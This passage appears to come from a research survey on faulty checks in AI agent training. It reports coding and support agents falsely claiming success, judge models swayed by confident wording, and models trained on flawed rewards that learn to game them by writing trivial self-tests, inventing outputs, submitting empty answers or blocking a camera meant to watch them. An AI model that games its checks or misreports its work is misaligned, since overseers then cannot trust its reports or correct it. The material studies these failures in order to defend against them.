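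Rajan's method can detect incomplete work because it compares behaviour on the cases that the issue describes. One patch in the SWE-smith runs was supposed to load 589 lexers (programs that split text into units) but loaded only 400. In Open-SWE-Traces, two tasks had tests that covered only unrelated changes, so a patch that ignored the issue earned a reward of 1. No person labelled any of these cases. In SWE-smith, a second model reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 patches that the first had called wrong and called another 32 wrong, which would raise the rate to 10.5%.

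The number of passing patches an audit finds wrong can depend more on how much evidence the auditor requires than on the tests themselves. In *TestJack* (2026), one agent writes tests for requirements that a passing patch may have missed, and a second agent judges those tests against the task description alone. Failing one valid test refutes the patch. According to Rajan, this method refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, including 43.5% of those on DeepSWE (the benchmark, not Together AI's agent of the same name). Rajan's own audit of DeepSWE confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344, or 0.9%. The two audits used different models and runs, but the large gap probably comes mostly from their different rules for calling a patch wrong.

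False rejections are also common in training data. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in some detail. In 55% of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks, the tests rejected a fix that at least one model family considered reasonable. Some tests, for example, call a private function that the issue never mentions. In a sample of 512 tasks, these false rejections occurred in 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

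An audit can show that a check accepts wrong work, but not that training with that check will teach an agent to produce more of it. The SWE-Gym audit used patches from before training. SWE-agent-LM-32B did learn from wrong patches, but Rajan did not measure what it learned from them or make any claim about the effects of training. Testing for such effects requires experiments that train agents on faulty checks and score them separately.

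### How many failures end in a claim of success

Audits of test suites examine an agent's work but not its report on that work. Advani compared agents' reports with their work in tau2-bench (customer service) and AppWorld (personal apps), treating the verdicts of the benchmarks' state-checking scripts as correct.

For tau2-bench, Advani searched the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs for phrases that indicated success or failure. Advani counted a message such as "your refund has been processed" as a false success claim, and one with "I cannot" or a transfer to a human agent as an honest failure. Advani set aside about a fifth of the messages as ambiguous because they contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The search wasn't necessary for AppWorld, because agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database when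 they finish. Advani used two agent designs that sometimes record "fail".

| Setting | Runs | Failures counted | False claims as a share of those failures | False claims as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 10.5% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 3,510 | 1,879 | 75.8% | 40.6% |

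The AppWorld share of 75.8% excludes 1,042 runs in which the agent recorded no status. If all of those runs failed, false claims made up about 49% of failures, close to the airline and retail figures. The AppWorld agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Even so, about 71% of the 2,014 "success" statuses recorded across the two designs were false.

In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, and Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims. The evidence for this is weak because telecom is the only setting of this kind, it produced just 15 false claims, and its tasks differ from those in the other two settings. The phrase search may also have missed some false claims in telecom, since many of its phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders. For example, it could miss an agent that wrongly tells a customer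 their phone should work now.

Models also differed widely. In tau2-bench, false claims made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

Some of the AppWorld results look like early stopping. On the easiest tasks, runs that ended in a false claim made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for honest failures. The false claims typically followed a series of calls that read information without changing anything. On the hardest tasks, runs that ended in a false claim made more calls than honest failures did, 51 compared with 34, so many of those agents made a false claim after a long attempt.

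All these figures depend on the state-checking scripts being right, and such scripts are sometimes wrong too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. It also cites a report that the script for deleting a record in WorkArena, a set of office tasks, would accept an agent that deleted unrelated records. Scripts like these can supply training rewards as well as benchmark scores, as when Ma and colleagues trained their agents on AppWorld.

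### Whether judge models notice a false claim

Advani also tested whether a judge model could tell false success claims from real successes without seeing the script's verdict. Five judges rated a sample of tau2-bench runs under five sets of instructions. In three of these, they saw the full run, the run without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool results. In the other two, they also had to follow a checklist or go through the run step by step.

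Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge scores each run by how likely it is to have failed, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of the five judges, 0.640, when it could not see the closing message, but scored 0.576 when it saw the full run. It scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions, so missing information does not seem to be the main problem. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

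To measure how much confident wording sways judges, Advani compared false success claims with honest failures. AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, meaning that the judges rated the honest run worse in roughly 70–82% of pairs, although both runs had failed. In a further test that changed only the wording, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, and two of the judges each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

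The AppWorld test is less informative because it included no successful runs. Advani compared false claims with honest failures, so the right answer was "not completed" every time, and a judge that gave this answer with equal confidence for every run would score 0.5. Three judges that saw only the sequence of calls to the apps scored no higher than 0.54, but this doesn't show that judges fail to recognise unfinished work from the actions alone. Advani also reports that the judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences as more complete.

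Simple classifiers ranked the tau2-bench runs better. Advani trained them on labelled runs, using the frequency of words and word pairs, and they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from their training data. In AppWorld, a similar classifier that used the sequence of calls reached 0.95. On both benchmarks, the classifiers were separating failed runs where the agent falsely claimed success from honest failures, so these scores don't measure how well they detect failure itself.

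Advani also compared the methods as a way to choose runs for human review. With a tenth of the runs flagged, a classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the reported precision (the share of flagged runs that were false claims) implies that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have caught only about 22% of the false claims by flagging a tenth of its runs. AUROC does not depend on the share of false claims, so the classifier's lead on that measure is unaffected, but the gap in practice is probably much smaller than 72% against 13%.

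The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of the task. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.7 or below. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83. Even in a familiar setting, half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. Advani recommends using it only to decide which runs a person should check.

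## Training experiments with faulty checks on code and arithmetic

Researchers test whether a model learns to exploit a check's mistakes by training it against a faulty check and measuring its work with a better one. They have mostly used arithmetic questions and short programming exercises, where a reliable second check is easy to obtain. In nearly all of these experiments, the attempt ends after the model writes a single answer, so it calls no tools and has no real choice of when to stop. The experiments therefore show when training makes a model exploit a faulty check, but they don't test premature stopping directly.

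### Errors planted in an arithmetic check

Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, each model made four attempts at each of 64 new questions. They introduced one kind of error at a time into the check, then tested the trained models on 500 more questions with an error-free check.

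| Error in the check during training | Qwen3-1.7B: correct answers | OLMo3-7B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
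| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers describe three outcomes: delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up performing almost as well as it would have with error-free training. Random errors and false rejections usually had this effect, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the check rejected half of its correct answers. Even a check that rejected every correct answer written in English caused only a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repeated words that fooled the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

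Training plateaued when the check accepted near misses. Both models soon produced answers within the tolerance almost every time, so the answers in nearly every group had identical scores and provided no training signal.

Training collapsed when the check accepted any answer containing "python". Both models ended up far worse at arithmetic than before training.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

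Either word guaranteed a reward, so the difference must come from what the models wrote along with it. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum much as before, usually correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and, since it couldn't run the program, made up the output, which training then reinforced along with the rest of the answer. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

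Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They score a model's answers with the error-free check, calculate the advantage of each answer, and average over the answers that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y),

where S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y under the error-free check. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are correct more often than the model's other answers. A negative value means that they are correct less often.

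They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a check that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that guaranteed a reward | Untrained answers containing it | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
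| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the instructions, which the model learned to copy over and over to earn the reward without attempting the sum. "Let me verify" was about as unhelpful by this measure but half as common, and it disappeared during training. According to the researchers, a rare phrase of this kind disappears because training also rewards correct answers, which seldom contain it. Phrases that tended to accompany correct answers spread even if they were rare at first, and led to a plateau.

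### How an error that is rare at first can take over

In these experiments, training could collapse even if the check accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because training can strongly reinforce one of those answers once the model finds it.

Suppose one of four attempts at a sum contains "python" and a made-up answer, and the other three are ordinary attempts, each with a 20% chance of being right. In about half of such groups (0.8³), all three ordinary attempts fail. The scores are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attempt with "python" gets an advantage of +1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. This makes the model a little more likely to write "python", so the check wrongly accepts more attempts, which reinforces "python" further.

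The experiments with planted errors also show that a check can accept fewer wrong answers and still be worse to train on. Egashira and colleagues changed the check that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only above the correct answer, or only below it. This one-sided check initially accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, but the models trained on it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas a two-sided tolerance does not favor either error.

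The effect also depends on how often the faulty check gives the undeserved reward. When "python" earned it 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models ignored the word and trained almost normally. This fits the comparison between stopping and continuing. A made-up answer that passes half the time earns more on average than honest attempts by an untrained model, which succeed about a fifth of the time, but much less than honest attempts by a model that is right 85% of the time. An unreliable shortcut therefore earns more than honest work mainly early in training or on hard tasks, where honest work usually fails.

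The starting model also makes a difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But it collapsed under checks that accepted near misses, where the other two models had only plateaued. It avoided collapse only when the researchers reduced the tolerance to 0.01%.

Using the error-free check at one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so they would still have passed the faulty check without solving the problem.

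### Training on three tests or a hundred

Planted errors are easy to study but artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of errors that a real set of tests already contained. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has an average of 3.1 tests per exercise. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests for each one. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 exercises under two conditions, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one and the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds.

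The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. The models then attempted 292 exercises they had not trained on, and Zhang scored every program with the extra tests. Before training, Zhang set a loss of 1.5 percentage points as the limit for calling the original tests harmless on average.

The Qwen model trained on the extra tests did better by only 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half of the limit. The experiment rules out a large drop in ability, but not the loss of a substantial part of the gain from training. Training improved the pass rate by only about 2 points on average across the held-out exercises, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

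The original tests did distort the training score. Models trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward than models trained on the extra tests but had no matching advantage on held-out exercises, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the wrong model.

Zhang could predict which exercises would produce this undeserved reward. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of falsely accepted programs for the same exercise during training. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the exercises were in the same order on both measures.) The correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 exercises that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests,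 compared with 2.1% on the rest.

Failing the extra tests does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that failed them and found that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid test inputs or time limits. The first version of the audit put the share at 68.84%, but this fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests. The shares for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%.

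About 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, but these corrections imply that only about 7% of rewarded programs were wrong. The original tests were therefore less lenient than they first appear, and the finding of little harm applies to a check that rewarded mostly correct programs.

### Why the undeserved reward did not grow

If the Qwen model had learned to exploit the weak tests, incorrect programs that passed them should have made up a growing share of rewarded programs. Their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang then ran new 800-step experiments with the other two models and again found no increase. The evidence is stronger for deepseek-coder than for Llama, because the Llama experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

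Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models were already making and did not teach them new ones. Zhang compared programs from the untrained models with programs written during training on 11 exercises where the check persistently accepted wrong answers. On 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs as among those written during training.

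One reason is that GRPO gives correct and wrong programs the same advantage if they pass in the same group. Training therefore favours wrong code without also favouring correct code only when every passing program in the group is wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups where the Qwen model had at least one passing program, and that share did not grow either.

The overall average could still hide damage on particular exercises. Among held-out exercises that the audit had flagged, the Qwen model trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the one trained on the extra tests, while the gap on the rest was 0.03 points. But deepseek-coder showed a difference of 1.39 points in the opposite direction, so this pattern is not reliable.

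### Weak tests in a larger training run

A less controlled experiment a year earlier gave a more worrying result. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and competitive programming. For the programming stage, the team kept 8,520 problems with tests that covered difficult edge cases, and rewarded a program only if it passed every test.

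To see how weaker tests would affect training, they added problems from other sources, including the training set of another coding model, DeepCoder. They had found wrong solutions that passed all of DeepCoder's selected tests but failed the official ones. With the added problems, the model's accuracy on a separate test set fell suddenly midway through training.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore edge cases, or to write simple programs that would be too slow on large inputs. Such programs would earn reward on weakly tested problems but fail stronger tests. This resembles an agent that does the easy part of a task and stops. However, they added unfiltered problems instead of weakening the tests on existing ones, so other faults in the new data could have caused the drop. In a companion experiment, they added problems whose tests might reject correct programs,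 and accuracy levelled off early without a sudden fall.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the experiments described so far, the model could not change the check. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave a model partial control over it. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. In each attempt, the model first wrote ten tests for the problem, then a program to solve it.

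A judge model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for whether they covered the problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward, which was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. For typical programs, this length penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0, which was large compared with the maximum of 1 for passing every test.

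Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward for the program also reinforces the choice of tests. After 300 to 400 steps, these models wrote better code than at the start, but their tests were already becoming narrow. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. One model's ten tests for it used nine single words and an empty string, so they did not check whether the function handled a sentence.

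After about 500 steps, the models typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, followed by an incorrect program that passed it. For a list-sorting problem, one model tested only 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the models wrote programs that returned a fixed value matching their test. The models earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on the researchers' own tests.

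The length penalty probably contributed. Both programs pass the repeated test, but returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, so the wrong program earns 0.016 more reward. Farquhar and colleagues also think the penalty strengthened the behaviour. The one-file yen fix benefits from a length penalty in the same way.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the method the paper is named after, trains the choice of tests only on the judge's score for those tests, and the program only on its own reward. A model therefore no longer gets any reward for writing easy tests to help itself later. The ten models trained this way got less reward than those trained normally but did better on the researchers' tests, and their programs for the sorting problem sorted the list.

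MONA can't prevent a shortcut that takes only one step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The overseer also has to judge each step by whether it looks useful, because if approval depends on how the attempt turns out, the agent again has an incentive to set up a shortcut. Agents trained this way can't learn good strategies from results that the overseer didn't foresee.

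The experiment's instructions told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini could already solve most problems of this kind and the researchers wanted to leave room for improvement. The instruction doesn't seem to be why the model learned to write easy tests, since models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also learned to write them without it.

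Of the four experiments, this one most resembles an agent that writes itself an easy test and declares the task done. The main difference is that the model's own tests determined its reward, whereas most coding agents are rewarded for passing hidden tests. The resemblance is closer when a judge model decides whether a coding agent has finished and relies on the agent's own test results.

### Why some faulty checks did much more harm than others

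The results seem to conflict. Planted errors destroyed a model's ability to do arithmetic, but errors already in MBPP's tests had little measurable effect.

| Experiment | Fault in the check | Can one shortcut work on most tasks? | Does a shorter answer earn more? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Accepts any answer with "python" | Yes | No | Collapse |
| Zhang | MBPP's original tests miss some mistakes | Not one that the models found | No | No measurable loss on average |
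| Chen and colleagues | Some added problems have weak tests | Possibly, by ignoring edge cases | No | Sudden fall in accuracy |
| Farquhar and colleagues | The model writes the tests | Yes | Yes | High reward, poor programs |

The difference between planted and natural errors can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and Joshi describe two studies in which natural errors by judge models ruined training on single answers. In one, the judge tended to accept answers with stock opening phrases, and eventually 94.26% of the trained model's answers read "Thought Process:". In the other, which used mathematics problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. Submitting an empty answer is an extreme form of stopping early, although the model was writing a single answer rather than abandoning a longer task.

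The evidence fits Gupta and Joshi's condition that a model must trigger an error often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues also tried a check that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The models had trouble keeping their answers within the range, so in most cases the check accepted less than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, and learning was only delayed. But the models triggered the error more often and learned less when the range was around 300 tokens (the units of text that a model writes), close to the length that answers reached under an error-free check.

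It also matters whether the same shortcut works on many tasks. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next one. In Zhang's experiment, a program that wrongly passed one exercise usually didn't work on another. Even for the exercise with the largest persistent group of truly wrong programs, all 55 were different. Stopping after the first test passes is more like writing "python", because an agent can do it on any task and it earns a reward wherever the tests are weak. This comparison is an inference, since none of these experiments let a model choose whether to stop early.

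A length penalty may matter as much. Zhang's reward had none, so correct programs, which passed more often, still received higher rewards on average. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the wrong program could receive a higher reward than the correct one because it was shorter. Zhang's reassuring result may therefore not hold for agents whose reward penalises long runs.

Training time explains less of the conflict. Zhang's 800-step runs showed no growth, even though they lasted longer than shortcuts took to appear in two other studies. Farquhar and colleagues saw the trivial tests at about 500 steps, after Zhang's main runs would have ended. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in a judge, and never exploited two of the eight.

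Only Farquhar and colleagues varied anything like the number of actions in each attempt. In a simple simulated grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box earned a reward of 1, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. When training optimized only the next action, with accurate approval from an overseer, the agent pushed in one box as intended. When training included rewards from further ahead, the agent learned to block the camera. If blocking the view took more boxes, training could include rewards from further ahead before the agent learned to do this. This agent prolonged the episode instead of ending it early, but the result suggests that long attempts allow shortcuts that do not exist in short ones. MBPP exercises cannot reveal such shortcuts,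 because the model writes only one program.

Model size does not resolve the conflict either. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo and again found delay, plateau and collapse with the same kinds of errors. Small and larger models are therefore both vulnerable to an easy shortcut. Size could still matter for natural errors. A more capable model might discover what many weak tests have in common, as Chen and colleagues suspect their larger model did, while a model with about a billion parameters might only repeat its usual mistakes. Settling this would require repeating Zhang's experiment with larger models, longer tasks and a penalty for extra work.

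## Training screen-operating agents on the verdicts of judge models

Developers often use a judge model's verdict to train agents that operate phones and desktop computers. Such an agent receives a screenshot, clicks, types or scrolls, and then receives the next screenshot. It usually ends the run with an explicit action. The phone agent in the manufacturer vivo's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) also uses this action to declare success or failure.

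### Why developers use judges, and what the judges see

A script that inspects the final state is usually more accurate than a judge, but someone has to write one for every task, which is impractical when a model generates tasks by the thousand. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and generality. Commercial apps also keep much of their data on company servers, where the training software can't read it. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *GUI-GENESIS* with mini-apps inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. If an agent orders a burger without onions, the training software can't read the definitive record of the order, but a judge can look at the order on the screen. *GUI-GENESIS* puts the judge's cost at about half a cent per run, compared with 17 cents a minute to rent a phone in the cloud.

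Developers differ in how much they show the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) uses a judge that sees only the instruction and the last screenshot. Such a judge can miss a failure, since some tasks require a change that it could see only by comparing earlier and later screens. Other judges receive every screenshot. The judge used by vivo also receives the agent's actions and everything the agent wrote. This record may explain an ambiguous screen, but it may also include a false claim of success.

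### Hiding the agent's words from the judge

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, tested how the judge's view of a run affects training. GPT-4o proposed more than 4,000 tasks from desktop screenshots, and the researchers sampled 725 for training. UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter agent, attempted each task in groups of 64 runs. A judge model scored every run 1 or 0, and the researchers trained the agent on these scores with a version of GRPO.

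One study compared the precision and recall of several versions of a judge model on a sample of runs that people had labelled. Precision is the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. The study then trained a separate agent with each version of the judge and tested each agent on part of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that checks results with scripts.

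| What the judge saw | Verdicts per run | Precision | Recall | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's words | One | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | One | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots | Four, all of which must accept | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

For every 100 successful runs in the sample, the judge that read the agent's words accepted about 75, along with 94 failed runs. Hiding the words reduced the number of accepted failures to 53, and requiring unanimous verdicts reduced it to 32. The strictest judge rejected almost half of the successful runs, but training on its verdicts produced the best agent. A judge that saw only the last screenshot had a precision of 47.5% and a recall of 40.4%, so it accepted many failed runs and missed most of the successful ones.

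The test covered only three apps (Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC), with one success rate for each version. On the full benchmark, scores typically varied by about a point between repeated tests of the same agent, so the 1.6-point steps in the table could be partly due to chance. The overall difference of 3.2 points is more convincing, particularly because test success rose with precision while recall fell.

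Yang and colleagues conclude that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, probably because an agent learns more about what to do from a positive reward. The measure t − a does not reflect this difference because it treats both errors alike. If a quarter of the sampled runs had succeeded, t − a would be 0.43 for the judge that read the agent's words and 0.40 for the strictest judge. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would favour the strictest judge, but only by about 14%. Another possible reason false acceptances did more harm is that the agent may have learned to write more persuasive messages for the judge that read them, raising that judge's false-acceptance rate during training. Yang and colleagues measured precision on runs from the untrained agent, so their figures can't show whether this happened.

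### Tasks that can't be done

Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 are infeasible, such as requests to use a feature that does not exist. An agent passes these by reporting failure, so they are a limited test of honest reporting.

With the strictest judge, training raised UI-TARS's success on the full benchmark from 17.7% to 20.2%, and on the feasible tasks from 11.3% to 15.8%. These figures imply that its success on the infeasible tasks fell from about 90% to 70%, or from 27 tasks to 21. Yang and colleagues noticed that the agent became worse at recognising infeasible tasks and suggested two causes. The judge may lack the software knowledge needed to recognise impossible requests, and its false acceptances may have made the agent overconfident. The untrained agent may also have reported failure too readily, which would have raised its score on infeasible tasks and lowered it on feasible ones.

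The agent became overconfident even though the training set included some infeasible tasks. When the researchers left these out, success on infeasible tasks in the three-app test fell from 41.3% to 22.1%, while success on feasible tasks changed little, from 25.4% to 24.2%. Hiding the agent's words prevents a persuasive message from earning an undeserved reward, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to admit failure on an ordinary task.

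### How much harm a lenient judge does

*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that a lenient judge trained weaker agents. This judge, which saw the screen and the agent's earlier actions, rejected few successful runs but accepted many failed ones, and its rewards during training were too optimistic. Another judge also received a picture of the completed task with the relevant parts of the screen marked, which raised accuracy on labelled runs from 76.8% to 92.1% with the same underlying model. The agents it trained were more successful and more stable.

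Even the better judge produced a slightly less successful agent than scripts did. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, UI-TARS succeeded on 26.7% of tasks before training, 30.2% after training with the better judge, and 32.8% after training with scripts. The difference between the judge and the scripts is about three of the benchmark's 116 tasks.

Cao and colleagues found an even smaller difference with a much more lenient judge. They had a model rebuild parts of real apps as small web applications, with code that could check each result exactly. They trained one agent in these applications using the judge's verdict and another using the code's score. When both agents then attempted 149 tasks in the real apps, human reviewers counted 62 successes for the agent trained on the judge's verdict and 63 for the other.

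The judge made many mistakes on rebuilt versions of the same 149 tasks. It accepted 107 of the code-trained agent's runs, while the code check counted only 73 complete successes. If the code was right, the judge accepted at least 34 of the 76 failed runs, or 45%. In one case, the judge missed that an agent had booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops. But there is no sign that training taught the agents to exploit this leniency. Before training, the judge accepted 37 more runs than the code did, and after training on the judge's verdicts, it accepted 33 more.

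ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) is also reassuring. Its judge had a relatively high false-acceptance rate, but training still improved results on separate benchmarks, and manual inspection found no substantial reward hacking. The report suggests that a failed run often contains many correct steps, and that rewarding these helps more than rewarding the mistakes hurts. This explanation is plausible for an agent still learning to use an interface, but it is less reassuring about premature stops, because rewarding a falsely accepted run also reinforces the decision to end it.

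The short tasks in Cao and colleagues' experiment may also explain why the judge did little harm. Successful runs in the rebuilt apps took fewer than six steps on average, so an agent had little work to skip.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan tried to compensate for the judge's mistakes instead of preventing them. They set aside a third of their own tasks, labelled the outcomes, and estimated the fraction of failed runs (a) and successful runs (t) that the judge accepted. They then applied the textbook correction for faulty labels, subtracting a from each verdict and dividing the result by t − a. Going by their figures, a was about 0.25 and t about 0.48 on Linux, so an accepted run received a reward of about 3.30 and a rejected one about −1.12.

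This correction would cancel out under GRPO, but Sumyk and Kosovan used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each run with a learned prediction of its reward, so the correction can affect training. They trained UI-TARS separately for each operating system and tested it on three benchmarks:

| Reward during training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
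| (Before training) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdict | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

On average, the correction raised success by 5.1 points, but by only 1.6 points for a single agent trained on all three systems. Oddly, the gain was smallest on Linux, where the judge was wrong about 39% of the time and there was plenty to correct. With one success rate per condition, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the correction rather than from variation between training runs.

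The correction could also discourage early stopping. Sumyk and Kosovan's formula discounts the final reward for every step the agent takes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, and an agent with unfinished work could take ten more steps for a 60% chance of finishing. With the Linux error rates, the uncorrected verdict gives an average reward of 0.25 for stopping now and 0.23 for continuing. The corrected verdict gives 0 for stopping and 0.36 for continuing, because unfinished work no longer earns anything on average. Sumyk and Kosovan report success rates but not run lengths, so it isn't known whether the correction had this effect on their agents.

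All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed while the agent learns. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the rates may differ between tasks and interfaces and may shift as the agent improves and reaches different screens. Training can also raise the false-acceptance rate, as it did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

If the Linux agent learned to leave unfinished work in a state that the judge accepted 60% of the time, the old correction would give that work an average reward of 1.53, compared with 1 for finished work. Without the correction, the averages would be 0.60 for unfinished work and 0.48 for finished work, so the correction would more than quadruple the extra reward for unfinished work. Sumyk and Kosovan propose estimating error rates separately for different kinds of task or app. Developers would also need to label new runs during training and update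 the estimates as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Asking the judge narrower questions

vivo changed the questions it asked the judge. Its original judge gave one overall verdict, under rules that let a run pass if it met any one of several conditions. The new judge checks a list of conditions separately, each against a particular screenshot, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. vivo also had the judge assess each run five times to reduce random variation.

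Suppose a user asks for a restaurant with a rating above 4.5, meals under 100 yuan and delivery. A judge model giving one overall verdict might accept the work of an agent that had set only the rating filter. An itemised check, which looks for evidence of each requirement on a list, is better suited to catching unfinished work, provided that the list is complete.

With the new procedure, success on vivo's benchmark of 150 tasks rose from 72.52% to 77.42%, a gain of about seven tasks. Because vivo introduced the itemised conditions and the five assessments together, the result does not show how much each contributed. The benchmark also relies on judge models, although it sends their disagreements to human experts. Part of the gain could therefore come from training the agent to a standard closer to the benchmark's.

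### An agent that learned to mislead its judge

An agent can also learn to produce outputs that cause the judge to make mistakes. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Meta's simulated phone apps, which the agent operates through tool calls instead of screenshots. The completion check takes each action that changes something and compares it with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a judge model for free text such as the body of a message.

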